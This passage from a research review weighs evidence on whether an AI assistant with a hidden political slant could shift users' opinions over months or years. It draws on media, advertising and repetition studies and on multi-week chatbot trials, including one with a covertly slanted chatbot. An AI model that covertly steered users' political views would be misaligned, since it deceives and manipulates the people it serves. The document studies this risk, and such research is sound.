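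That is an average over whole towns, where most people didn't watch Fox. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan divided that average by the size of the audience, which they knew only roughly. They concluded that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The range is too wide to tell whether the effect on each viewer was modest or large.

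In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Yurukoglu used differences in Fox News's channel number as a natural experiment. People flick through channels from the lowest number upwards, so they watch Fox a little more where the cable company has given it a low number. An average of 2.5 extra minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points. The average is so short because most households watch none and a few watch for hours. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose news they like and their opinions shift as they watch, and used it to estimate how elections would have gone without Fox.

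| Presidential election | Estimated fall in the Republican vote share without Fox News (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 |
| 2004 | 3.59 |
| 2008 | 6.34 |

This growth looks like an effect that builds up, and is the most striking evidence of one in media research. But Fox's audience grew over those years and its coverage became more conservative, so the total would have risen even if no individual viewer's opinion had kept shifting. The estimates also extrapolate from the effect of a few minutes' viewing to the effect of removing the whole channel. The 2000 figure agrees with DellaVigna and Kaplan's, which used a different method, but the later figures have no such check.

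For *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. They used quizzes to check that this group was watching. At the end of the month, the group knew more about what CNN had covered and differed from the other viewers in some of their views. For example, they were more favourable to voting by mail and less worried that a Biden victory would lead to attacks on the police.

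Bennett and Iyengar would have expected committed partisans to resist, but these viewers did not, at least on current events. By the time of a survey about two months later, most of the differences had faded, but most of the viewers had also gone back to Fox. They may have forgotten what they had learned, or Fox may have persuaded them back. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second is more troubling for someone who keeps using one slanted source, because no other source would persuade them back.

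### Changing the feed

For the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics on several experiments with users who had agreed to take part. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that had more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, the researchers moved users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the sites and saw a different mix of posts, including more political ones, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

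In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed over 23,000 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, again for three months. They found no effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured. The study was precise enough to rule out shifts larger than about 0.12 SD, which is 3 points on a scale with an SD of 25. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote and found no effect on their polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but that result did not meet the standard of evidence the team had set in advance.

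This is good evidence that removing or rearranging a feed for a few months changes little. It is weaker evidence of what years on the feed had already done. If part of every shift is permanent, that part will remain after three months without the source, and the people who lost the source will look just like those who kept it.

An experiment on X found this kind of asymmetry. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. They were also about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress. Switching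 the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it.

The researchers found that the algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and that some users began to follow conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after the algorithm was turned off, which explains why the shift in opinion lasted. A shift can therefore last without anyone remembering the original messages, if those messages lead people to choose new sources. Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side, so even the clearest effect was limited.

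In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find a change in dislike. They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election. Participants warmed to the opposing party by about 2 points out of 100 when they saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about as much when they saw more. The results may differ from those of the Meta experiments because Meta's researchers changed the sources and order of posts in general, while this team targeted the posts most likely to make people angry.

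### What carries over to assistants

The campaign results apply least well to AI assistants. Campaigns face opposing campaigns and end on election day, whereas a slanted assistant has no opponent inside the conversation and no end date. Bartels expected consistent messages that favour one side to produce sizeable changes over time, and the Fox News studies support this to some extent. But Fox is a good precedent only for assistants that lean one way as consistently as it does.

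Assistants may also bring back the audience that television lost, people who come across politics while looking for something else, which would weaken the argument from self-selection. But Bennett and Iyengar's reply about entertainment would then apply, because a hint of politics in one answer out of fifty is not a clear message that people see repeatedly. The political messages on Fox and in the Perry campaign were much more concentrated. Someone who asks an assistant about the news every morning is closer to a Fox viewer than someone who asks it to fix a formula is.

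Because an AI assistant can hold a conversation, it is more like the friends and relatives in the Erie County study than like the radio. Lowery and De Fleur list the advantages these people had over formal propaganda: they could answer objections as they came up, they reached people who ignored the campaign, and their listeners didn't suspect them of trying to persuade. An assistant could have all three advantages, but its approval doesn't matter to the listener in the way a friend's or relative's does. In the British experiment, the extra effect of conversation over a written message had mostly disappeared after a month.

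The media evidence is thinnest on length of exposure, where it matters most. Randomised studies have tested exposures ranging from a single advertisement to about three months. Evidence on longer exposure comes only from natural experiments, such as the spread of Fox News, and surveys of viewers who chose what to watch. Over its first four years, Fox moved the vote in an average town by about half a percentage point. Fox is a better precedent for an AI assistant with a steady slant and daily users than an advertisement whose effect fades in a week. The later estimates of 3 to 6 points are the closest this literature comes to showing a large cumulative effect, but they depend on modelling assumptions.

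## What advertising research found about repetition

Companies have studied repeated exposure for longer than political scientists have, and some of their experiments lasted a year or more. They usually measure sales, which show preferences more directly than survey answers do but also depend on price, habit and what is in stock. Most people also care less about their brand of crisps than about their politics, so advertising results may overstate how easily political opinions change.

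### A year of extra advertising

In the 1980s, the market research company IRI ran a system called BehaviorScan in several American test markets. It could send different television advertisements to different households by cable and record what they bought. *How TV Advertising Works* (Lodish and colleagues, 1995) analysed 389 "split-cable" tests of this kind. According to *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests* (Hu, Lodish and Krieger), one of its conclusions was that bigger advertising budgets do not generally raise sales. New products responded more than established ones.

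*A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect* covers tests of advertising for established products. For a year, one group of households saw more advertising for a product than a matched control group did. Then the extra advertising stopped, and the researchers tracked both groups for another two years.

When the extra advertising had no significant effect in the first year, it also had none, on average, in the next two. Knowledge at Wharton's *how and when advertising works* generalizes this into a rule that advertising that fails in the short term will also fail in the long term. The finding doesn't fully support that rule, because an average of zero could include a few late successes offset by a few late declines. But the snack company Frito-Lay found a similar pattern in its own tests. When an advertisement worked, the effect almost always appeared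 within six months, and in all but one case within three.

These results count against the idea that an influence can stay invisible for a year and then emerge. If many of the failed campaigns had produced delayed effects, the average over all of them should have shown it. However, the extra advertising lasted only one year, so the tests show what happens after exposure stops, whereas someone who uses a slanted assistant for three years continues to be exposed.

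When an advertising campaign had a significant effect on sales in its first year, extra sales over the next two years roughly doubled its total impact. Most of the gain came from households buying more of the product.

That is far more carryover than the usual estimates of fading imply. Wind and Sharp (2009), in *Advertising Empirical Generalizations*, list 23 regularities that researchers presented at a Wharton conference. One is that advertising typically has a half-life of three to four weeks. If the effect of a steady year-long campaign halved every four weeks, the sales after it ended would add only about 11% to the first year's total, compared with about 100% for the successful campaigns.

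The most likely explanation is that the first purchases led to later ones. Someone who tries a product because of an advertisement may like it and keep buying it long after forgetting the advertisement. Similarly, in the experiment on X's feed, users kept following the activists whom the algorithm had introduced. In both cases, the habit outlasts the message that started it, so a follow-up survey of what people remember or believe could miss the part of an assistant's influence most likely to last, such as a news source that it led someone to adopt.

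Chance may also explain part of the doubling. The researchers selected tests with a significant first-year effect, and in some of those the advertising group would have happened to contain keener buyers, who would have kept buying more in the second and third years too. Matching the groups beforehand reduces this problem but can't remove it.

### The average across 288 brands

The split-cable tests took place in a few markets and covered products whose makers paid for the tests. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) is broader. It compares television advertising with weekly sales for 288 well-known brands of groceries and household goods in more than 12,000 American shops from 2010 to 2014.

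The study was not a randomised experiment, and companies advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so a simple comparison would overstate advertising's effect. Shapiro and colleagues therefore controlled for lasting differences between shops, seasonal patterns and national trends. The remaining differences in advertising were largely accidental, because television stations sell airtime mostly in bulk and months ahead. Comparing counties on either side of the border between two television markets gave nearly identical results.

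Their measure is the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The table converts several estimates into the effect of doubling a brand's advertising, assuming the elasticity stays the same over such a large change.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Rise in sales if advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of published studies | above 0.15 | above 11% |
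| Rule of thumb listed by Wind and Sharp | 0.1 | 7% |
| Split-cable tests, established products, 1982–1988 | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| 288 brands, mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 288 brands, median | 0.014 | 1% |

The estimates are smaller when researchers have less freedom to choose which results to report. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that published studies overstate the effect of advertising partly because journals prefer studies that find one. They also suggest that television advertising has become less effective since the 1980s. However, *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, by Hu, Hayati and colleagues, describes earlier split-cable results that pointed to an improvement after the mid-1990s.

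For two-thirds of the brands, advertising's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. At typical profit margins, more than 80% of all the brands would have earned more by cutting their advertising in an average week. To check whether imprecision was to blame, Shapiro and colleagues looked only at brands whose data gave at least an even chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05. The estimates for these brands clustered even closer to zero. No single brand's result proves much, but the low centre of the distribution is well established.

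This strongly supports the minimal-effects reading when familiar brands run extra advertisements. But the method can detect an advertisement's effect on sales only for up to a year, and the main estimates assume that 90% of the effect carries over from each week to the next. Slower build-up is lost when the researchers remove lasting differences between shops. If people in one city prefer a brand because it has advertised there since their childhood, the analysis treats that preference as a fixed feature of the city.

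### When even a million people are too few

Lasting differences between people also make advertising experiments imprecise. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. Most reached millions of customers, and together the campaigns cost $2.8 million. Even so, the typical experiment produced a range of plausible returns more than 100 percentage points wide. A company might learn only that its return was somewhere between a loss of 40% and a gain of 60%.

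An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign that cost 14 cents per person. With a 50% profit margin, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Customers spent $7 on average over the period, but the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The study therefore had to detect a 35-cent effect that was only 0.0047 standard deviations.

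An experiment with two million people, half of whom saw the advertisements, would probably detect this effect. An experiment with 200,000 people would find no significant effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign was a success.

Only ten of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the typical experiment would have needed nine times as many people to do so.

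So a finding of "no significant effect" may mean only that the study had low statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. The same caution applies to opinions. In the illustrative case, a slanted assistant pushes opinion by 0.1 points a day, which is 0.004 SD, almost exactly the size of the effect Lewis and Rao describe.

This argument has a limit that defenders of the cumulative-influence reading sometimes overlook. Low power makes a null result uninformative, but an uninformative result isn't evidence of a hidden effect. A study too small to detect 0.004 SD may also still rule out larger effects. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources excluded shifts above about 0.12 SD after three months, which rules out a dramatic effect. Asking which effects a study's confidence interval excludes is usually more useful than asking whether the result was significant.

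Comparing people who happened to see a message with people who didn't, without an experiment, would make matters worse. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the company shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the difference in purchase rates between those who saw it and those who didn't would be about 600 times the true effect. Heavy users of AI assistants surely differ from light users in many ways, so a survey comparing their opinions would have the same problem.

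### The second exposure and the twentieth

None of these studies isolates the effect of repeating the same message to one person. According to Wind and Sharp's list, the first exposures in a period have the greatest effect on sales, and each later one adds less. A panel of 80 advertising specialists rated this among the most important and most certain of the 23 regularities. They had less confidence in the half-life of three to four weeks. Knowledge at Wharton's article lists the old advertising rule that people need at least three exposures before an ad has any effect among several beliefs of doubtful truth. If the rule is wrong, returns diminish from the start, and the S-shaped curve, under which a test of one exposure would understate the effect of ten, is less likely.

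Repetition can also backfire. In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Schmidt and Eisend found that recall of an advertisement rose steadily until at least the eighth exposure, while attitudes towards the brand peaked after about ten exposures and then declined. Advertisers call this decline "wear-out". Lodish likewise concluded from his tests that companies need to change their message often, because customers get bored.

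Wind and Sharp also list the finding that people learn more from exposures with long gaps between them than from the same number close together. Daily use of an assistant spreads exposures over months, which should help people remember them. But the finding is about learning, and it is less clear that it holds for approval.

Psychologists have found the same rise and fall with things that carry no argument. People tend to like a shape, a face or a foreign word more after seeing it several times, which is known as the mere exposure effect. *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya and colleagues, 2017) pooled the results of 81 articles and found that liking rose over the early exposures and fell after many.

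Applying the mere-exposure findings directly to an assistant's slant would be a stretch. Participants saw the same item each time, but an assistant's user never sees the slant as a distinct item that could become familiar and therefore likeable. The user becomes familiar with the assistant itself, so mere exposure is perhaps better evidence that people will come to like and trust their assistant than that they will adopt its opinions.

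Repeated claims also come to seem truer, and this illusory truth effect is closer to the influence an assistant might have. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, whether they were true or false, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth. Later experiments found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew.

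Repetition makes a statement seem truer even when nobody gives a reason to believe it. This illusory truth effect occurs even when exposures are weeks apart, and people don't have to notice it. But it levels off quickly. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised perceived truth the most, with each further exposure adding less.

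An assistant that made the same false claim to a user every week would therefore have most of its effect on the user's belief in the first few weeks. If it instead made a different claim with the same slant each week, each one could have the larger effect seen in early repetitions. These experiments did not test whether a hundred slightly more believable claims add up to a changed attitude. Someone can believe more of what they hear about the costs of a policy and still support it.

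### Preferences that last for decades

The best evidence that consumer preferences build up slowly comes from people who moved between states. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied them in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* to find out why brands of packaged goods have very different market shares in different parts of the United States. People in one state may buy more of a brand because it is cheaper or more widely available there, or because they grew up with it. Comparing lifelong residents of different states can't separate these explanations. Comparing new arrivals with their neighbours can help, because both groups face the same shops, prices and advertisements but have different past experience with the brands.

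Bronnenberg and colleagues combined records of households' purchases with a survey of where people had lived. About 60% of the difference in purchases between the old state and the new one disappeared as soon as people moved. Half of the remaining 40% was still there after 20 years, and people's purchases showed traces of where they had lived 50 years before.

If a brand had half the market in one state and 30% in another, people who moved from the first to the second would buy it about 38% of the time soon after they arrived, and still about 34% of the time two decades later. This slow decline would not be visible in either state's weekly sales figures, and a one-year experiment would barely detect it.

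This supports the cumulative-influence reading in one important respect. Preferences for things as trivial as ketchup can reflect decades of experience, but an analysis like that of Shapiro and colleagues would treat those preferences as fixed local differences and remove them. The two studies are compatible because an extra month of advertising can have almost no effect on a preference that years of experience created.

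There are two reasons for caution. Where people lived determined which advertisements they saw, but also what their parents bought, what their friends served and what they got used to eating. The study measures the combined effect of all these influences, and advertising may account for little of it. People also reinforce their preference each time they buy the brand, whereas reading an AI's answer about taxes does not by itself involve a similar repeated action.

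If old preferences take decades to fade, a new environment would also change them slowly. An assistant that someone starts using at 50 would have decades of earlier experience to displace. People who grow up with an assistant have less such experience, so the same reasoning suggests they would be more open to its influence, though this is an extrapolation from findings about groceries.

When people moved, 60% of the difference disappeared immediately. The prices, advertisements and what stores stocked in their new location mattered more than whatever they had absorbed over the years.

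### Long experiments at Pandora and Google

Two technology companies ran long randomised experiments on how much advertising they showed. Writers on long-term effects often cite these experiments because the short-run answer turned out to be wrong.

Pandora, an internet radio service, plays advertisements to listeners who don't pay. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million of them. Pandora randomly assigned each listener to one of nine groups for 21 months, and the group with the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. The effect of extra advertisements on people's use of the service was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown.

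For 18 months, a second Pandora experiment changed the number of advertisements per hour for over seven million users. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on how much people listened took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions stabilised in less than six months.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a paper from Google, warns that the short-term effect of a change to a website doesn't always predict the long-term one. Its main example, also summarised in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, is "ads blindness", in which users who see more or worse advertisements on the search page gradually become less likely to interact with any of them. Better experiences have the opposite effect, "sightedness". An ordinary test would show that more advertisements bring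 in more money, because it would end before users had learned to ignore them. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) says that Google halved the advertising on mobile devices as a result of this work.

These experiments measured how well people tolerate advertisements. Pandora's listeners used the service less and Google's users stopped clicking, but neither experiment measured whether the advertisements persuaded anyone to prefer a product. The results are good evidence that a response to repeated exposure can keep growing for a year and that a month-long experiment can underestimate it by a factor of three, but they are no evidence that opinions respond the same way.

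If anything, repetition worked against the advertisers, because people got better at avoiding or ignoring the messages the longer they were exposed to them. Someone who noticed that an assistant kept steering them towards one party might react like Google's users and learn to skip those parts of its answers, or like Pandora's and use it less. But a slant inside an otherwise useful answer would be much harder to learn to ignore than a labelled search advertisement or a radio advertisement that interrupts the music.

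## Trials in which people used AI chatbots for days or weeks

Almost all the evidence so far comes from either single sessions with an AI or years of exposure to another medium. In a few trials, people used a chatbot over periods ranging from five days to eight weeks. One of these trials measured how a chatbot with a hidden political slant affected people's attitudes, which makes it the closest thing to a direct test of the cumulative-influence reading.

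### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Joshua Kalla also worked on the Chen experiments and the review of campaign contact. He preregistered the trial, putting his plan on record in advance, which left him less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

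The trial randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot with a hidden task, which was to argue against each participant's initial view of a certain economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally in conversation. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third group then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

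The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the slant alone. Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of using one compared with not using one.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, less than a tenth of the 0.36 SD shift from the single overt conversation. Kalla equates these to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had an SD of 30 points, the shifts would be about 1 and 11 points.

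The third group makes the small stealth effect much more informative. One conversation changed that group's views on the policy, and the survey detected the change. The small stealth effect therefore can't be explained by people's views on the policy being fixed or by the survey being too insensitive to register a change.

The comparison slightly favors the overt conversation. It came at the end, so its effect had presumably not yet faded, while the stealth total includes pushes made up to eight weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD after a month, still about four times the stealth effect.

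Kalla's abstract gives no margin of error for either figure and omits how often the policy came up, how many people dropped out, and which language model the chatbot used. The sample size allows a rough estimate of the precision. If the three groups were equal in size and everyone answered the final survey, a simple comparison of two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's starting attitudes might reduce that to about ±0.05 SD. On those assumptions, the stealth effect can't be distinguished from zero, but an effect much above 0.12 SD is unlikely. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources found about the same upper limit after three months.

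### Too little opening, or too low a dose

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In a piece subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", Tadepalli had argued much the same nine days earlier.

Tadepalli was writing mainly about persuaders who struggle to get attention. The trial extends that argument to a persuader who had an audience for eight weeks and still achieved very little. Even someone who controls an assistant has to wait for users to bring up the right subject, unless the assistant raises it unprompted. The trial is the best evidence so far for the minimal-effects reading, because it tested the setting where that reading had seemed most likely to fail.

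Defenders of the cumulative-influence reading can answer that exposure to the slant was low. The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone in the group, including any participants who never mentioned the policy. If the slant had no effect on those people, its effect on the others must have been larger than 0.034 SD. The table shows how much larger for several hypothetical shares of participants who mentioned the policy.

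| Share of participants for whom the policy came up | Implied average effect on them (SD) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

The trial would produce the same result whether stealth persuasion is about as strong as overt persuasion but rare (first row) or weak even when it happens (last row).

The autocomplete experiments fit the upper rows better. In those experiments, covertly slanted suggestions moved people by about 12 points out of 100 when everyone had to write about the issue. If hidden persuasion can work that well when people are writing about the issue, the most likely reason for a shift of only 1 point over eight weeks is that the issue seldom came up. However, a chatbot that adds a sentence of argument to a reply about someone's household budget is a much weaker intervention than a writing tool that slants every suggestion.

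How much the missing frequency matters depends on what one wants to predict. The average effect is tiny, and it is the right estimate of what a similar slant would do to people who use chatbots as these participants did. But it could be far too low for someone who asks an assistant about the news every morning. Defenders of the minimal-effects reading have to assume that political questions will remain a small part of what people ask. They seem to be a small part now, although AI search summaries already give many voters election information.

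The trial also covered only one policy, while a real slant could affect answers about taxes, policing and immigration. Covering more subjects wouldn't by itself increase the effect on each opinion. If a slant moved each of ten unrelated opinions by 1 point, the average shift would still be 1 point. The effect on each would be larger only if answers about one subject also shifted opinions on the others, for example by changing how a person thinks about government in general. In the experiment with summaries of historical events, a summary of one strike in 1919 may have shifted readers' opinions of strikes in general, but that result was fragile.

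The chatbot was slanted against each participant's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. This design tests whether an assistant can change people's views, but not whether it would make them more extreme by agreeing with them. It may also have produced a larger effect than a uniform slant would, since in Britain the people who started out opposed moved furthest. A company or government with a cause, however, would push everyone in the same direction, and a shift of one percentage point could then decide a very close referendum.

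Finally, the chatbot addressed the policy only when the conversation led to it. A chatbot could instead raise the policy unprompted or work it into answers on loosely related subjects. That would expose people to more persuasion but make the slant easier to notice, and people who noticed it could complain, switch to a competitor or argue back. The trial does not show how this trade-off would turn out, and a persuader's best strategy may lie somewhere between hidden slant and open argument.

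### From eight weeks to a year

The earlier illustrations of accumulation assumed a push of 0.1 points a day because no experiment had provided an estimate. Kalla's result allows a rough one. If the SD is 30 points, the total effect after eight weeks is about 1 point, which implies a push of a little under 0.04 points a day under either accumulation model. The next table projects that push forward. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the pushes arrive evenly, that 40% of each remains after 30 days, and that neither saturation nor opposing influences reduce the total.

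| What happens to each push | After 8 weeks (points) | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it fades at one rate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 14% never fades | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10 |
| A quarter fades with a one-year half-life | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 30% never fades | 1.0 | 4.5 | 21 |

The first and last rows apply the two models set out earlier to the same trial result, giving 1.2 and 4.5 points after a year. The follow-up with a median of ten months found that less of the effect remained than the last row implies, so a figure between 1 and 3 points is more believable. Even 4.5 points is less than half the effect of the single overt conversation.

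The five-year column is much less reliable than the one-year column. Over five years a person would change jobs, hear rival arguments, and probably replace the assistant several times, and the new ones might not be slanted the same way. The 21 points also depend on the 20th slanted answer about a policy having as much effect as the first.

Uncertainty in the trial matters at least as much as the choice of model. If the true effect after eight weeks were 0.12 SD, near the top of the rough margin, every figure in the table would be about three and a half times as large, and the one-year range would be 4 to 16 points. If the true effect were zero, every figure would be zero. The trial therefore leaves room for the moderate build-up that the cumulative-influence reading proposes, but the larger totals aren't evidence that it occurs, because the growth after week eight comes entirely from the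 assumptions.

The trial does rule out fast accumulation at this dose. With ordinary use, a slanted assistant did not visibly change its users' views on one economic policy within a couple of months, though some versions of the worry imply that it would.

### Four weekly conversations in Italy

The other trials had higher doses because the researchers set the topic of every conversation. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recruited Italian adults through a survey company in spring 2025 and asked them to discuss one subject with one language model once a week for four weeks. The subject was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model.

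Each session had ten turns. Participants had to begin by writing at least 50 words about their position, and the website offered them ready-made ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. The researchers added hidden instructions to the participants' messages, telling the model to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words, and never let the person change the subject.

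The models had no instructions to argue for a particular side. They acted more like critical tutors than campaigners, so the four sessions may not have pushed users in a consistent direction, which a cumulative effect requires. The trial also had no group without an AI.

After each session, participants used sliders to rate how strong their initial arguments were, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the model had seemed. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

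A companion analysis, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), followed the answers of the 770 people who finished. Most stayed near where they started. Across the sliders, the typical change from one week to the next was about 10 points up or down, and people who rated their initial arguments as very strong rarely moved to a low rating. Their answers about how much they had changed varied more, and many fell between 60 and 90 out of 100.

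Oddly, people reported changing their views a lot while still rating their original arguments as strong. Some may have meant that they had learned something or refined their position. Others may have been polite about a conversation that the researchers had obviously arranged for a purpose. Whatever the reason, one can't add the weekly reports together, because answering 70 four weeks in a row doesn't mean that someone moved 280 points.

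The steady ratings are weaker evidence against AI influence than they look. Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so it already included any effect of that conversation. Steady ratings over the next three weeks could mean that the conversations had no effect, or that the first one had an effect and the others added nothing more (saturation). Both possibilities count against a rapid build-up from repeating the same subject, but saturation would allow for a large initial effect.

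Of the 2,644 users who registered for Carrillo and colleagues' trial, 814 (31%) completed all four assigned debates with an AI, and 770 remained after quality checks. Lost connections and incomplete surveys explain some of the losses, but the low completion rate still fits the suspicion that people won't keep up demanding conversations of this kind. Those who finished were presumably more patient or more interested than average, and they may have reacted differently from the people who left.

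The title of the companion analysis makes a bolder claim, that models persuade only people who are psychologically susceptible. Carrillo and colleagues found that trust in language models, measured before each session, was the strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking hard also tended to report more change. Measured characteristics of the person and the conversation explained about 17% of the variation in these reports. Also accounting for each person's typical level of reported change raised the share to 55%, which means that some people reported more change than others week after week.

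People who trust AI may really be easier to persuade, which would affect how to interpret an average. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that a tenth of people moved by 10 and the rest didn't move. But people who trust AI may instead be more willing to say that it influenced them. Because the study relies on people's own reports and has no comparison group, it can't show whether they were persuaded or just felt that they were, so the evidence doesn't justify the word "only" in the title.

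### Five days of personal advice

The early effects of daily use may appear somewhere other than in political opinions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, September 2026) reports a trial about people's relationship with the chatbot itself. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking it for advice about their personal relationships, on assigned topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship or family tie. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992.

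The researchers varied what personal information the chatbot had about participants. For one group it had none. For another it received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, as an assistant with memory would. For the third it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about personality, hobbies and life events, which participants had filled in beforehand.

Several ratings rose from day to day. The table gives the estimates for the group without personalisation, on the questionnaires' own scales. Average closeness was about 4.2 on its scale.

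| Rating after each session | Average rise per session | Implied rise from first to fifth session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Its competence | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Its usefulness | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Depth and intimacy of what the person shared | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Unlike the convictions in Italy, these ratings grew with repeated use. The analysis fitted a straight line through the five days, so the estimates don't show whether the rise was slowing by the end. No group spent the week without a chatbot, so some of the increase may come from the order of the topics or from people getting used to the questionnaire. But at least some of it probably came from use, because perceived appropriateness stayed flat, and a general drift in how people answered should have raised that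 too.

After the five days, people were also more ready to agree that it is acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot (up by 0.74), to seek friendship from one (0.47), to seek care from one (0.45) and to ask one for advice (0.17). Akbulut and colleagues didn't have the chatbot argue for any of this. The attitudes seem to have shifted through use rather than argument, which is the kind of influence the cumulative-influence reading describes. But unlike a view on taxation, these attitudes concerned what participants had just spent the week doing, and people often come to approve of what they find themselves doing.

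Personalisation made much less difference than repetition. Participants could tell that the personalised chatbots had information about them, but felt no closer to their chatbot than the control group did. In a task at the end of the week, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household item, some of them impossible. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible uses than the control group did. Those who used the version with memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons, so it might be chance.

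After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. These SDs measure the variation left over in the statistical model, so the figures aren't comparable with the attitude results above. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know a stranger's life may come across as presumptuous. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, but it had the same instructions to tailor its replies, which may have been enough to put people off. The gap narrowed during the week, mainly in the questionnaire group.

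A single-session experiment would have detected only the initial aversion. This lends some support to the objection that short tests of personalisation understate the effect it can have over a longer acquaintance. The support is limited because the personalised groups were catching up with the control group and did not clearly overtake it.

Memory increased how much people revealed about themselves. The researchers counted pieces of personal information in participants' messages, and the count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Participants did not report sharing more, so they may not have noticed. An assistant with memory could therefore come to know its user better than a short experiment allows for, but the evidence on personalised arguments gives little reason to expect that this would make it much more persuasive.

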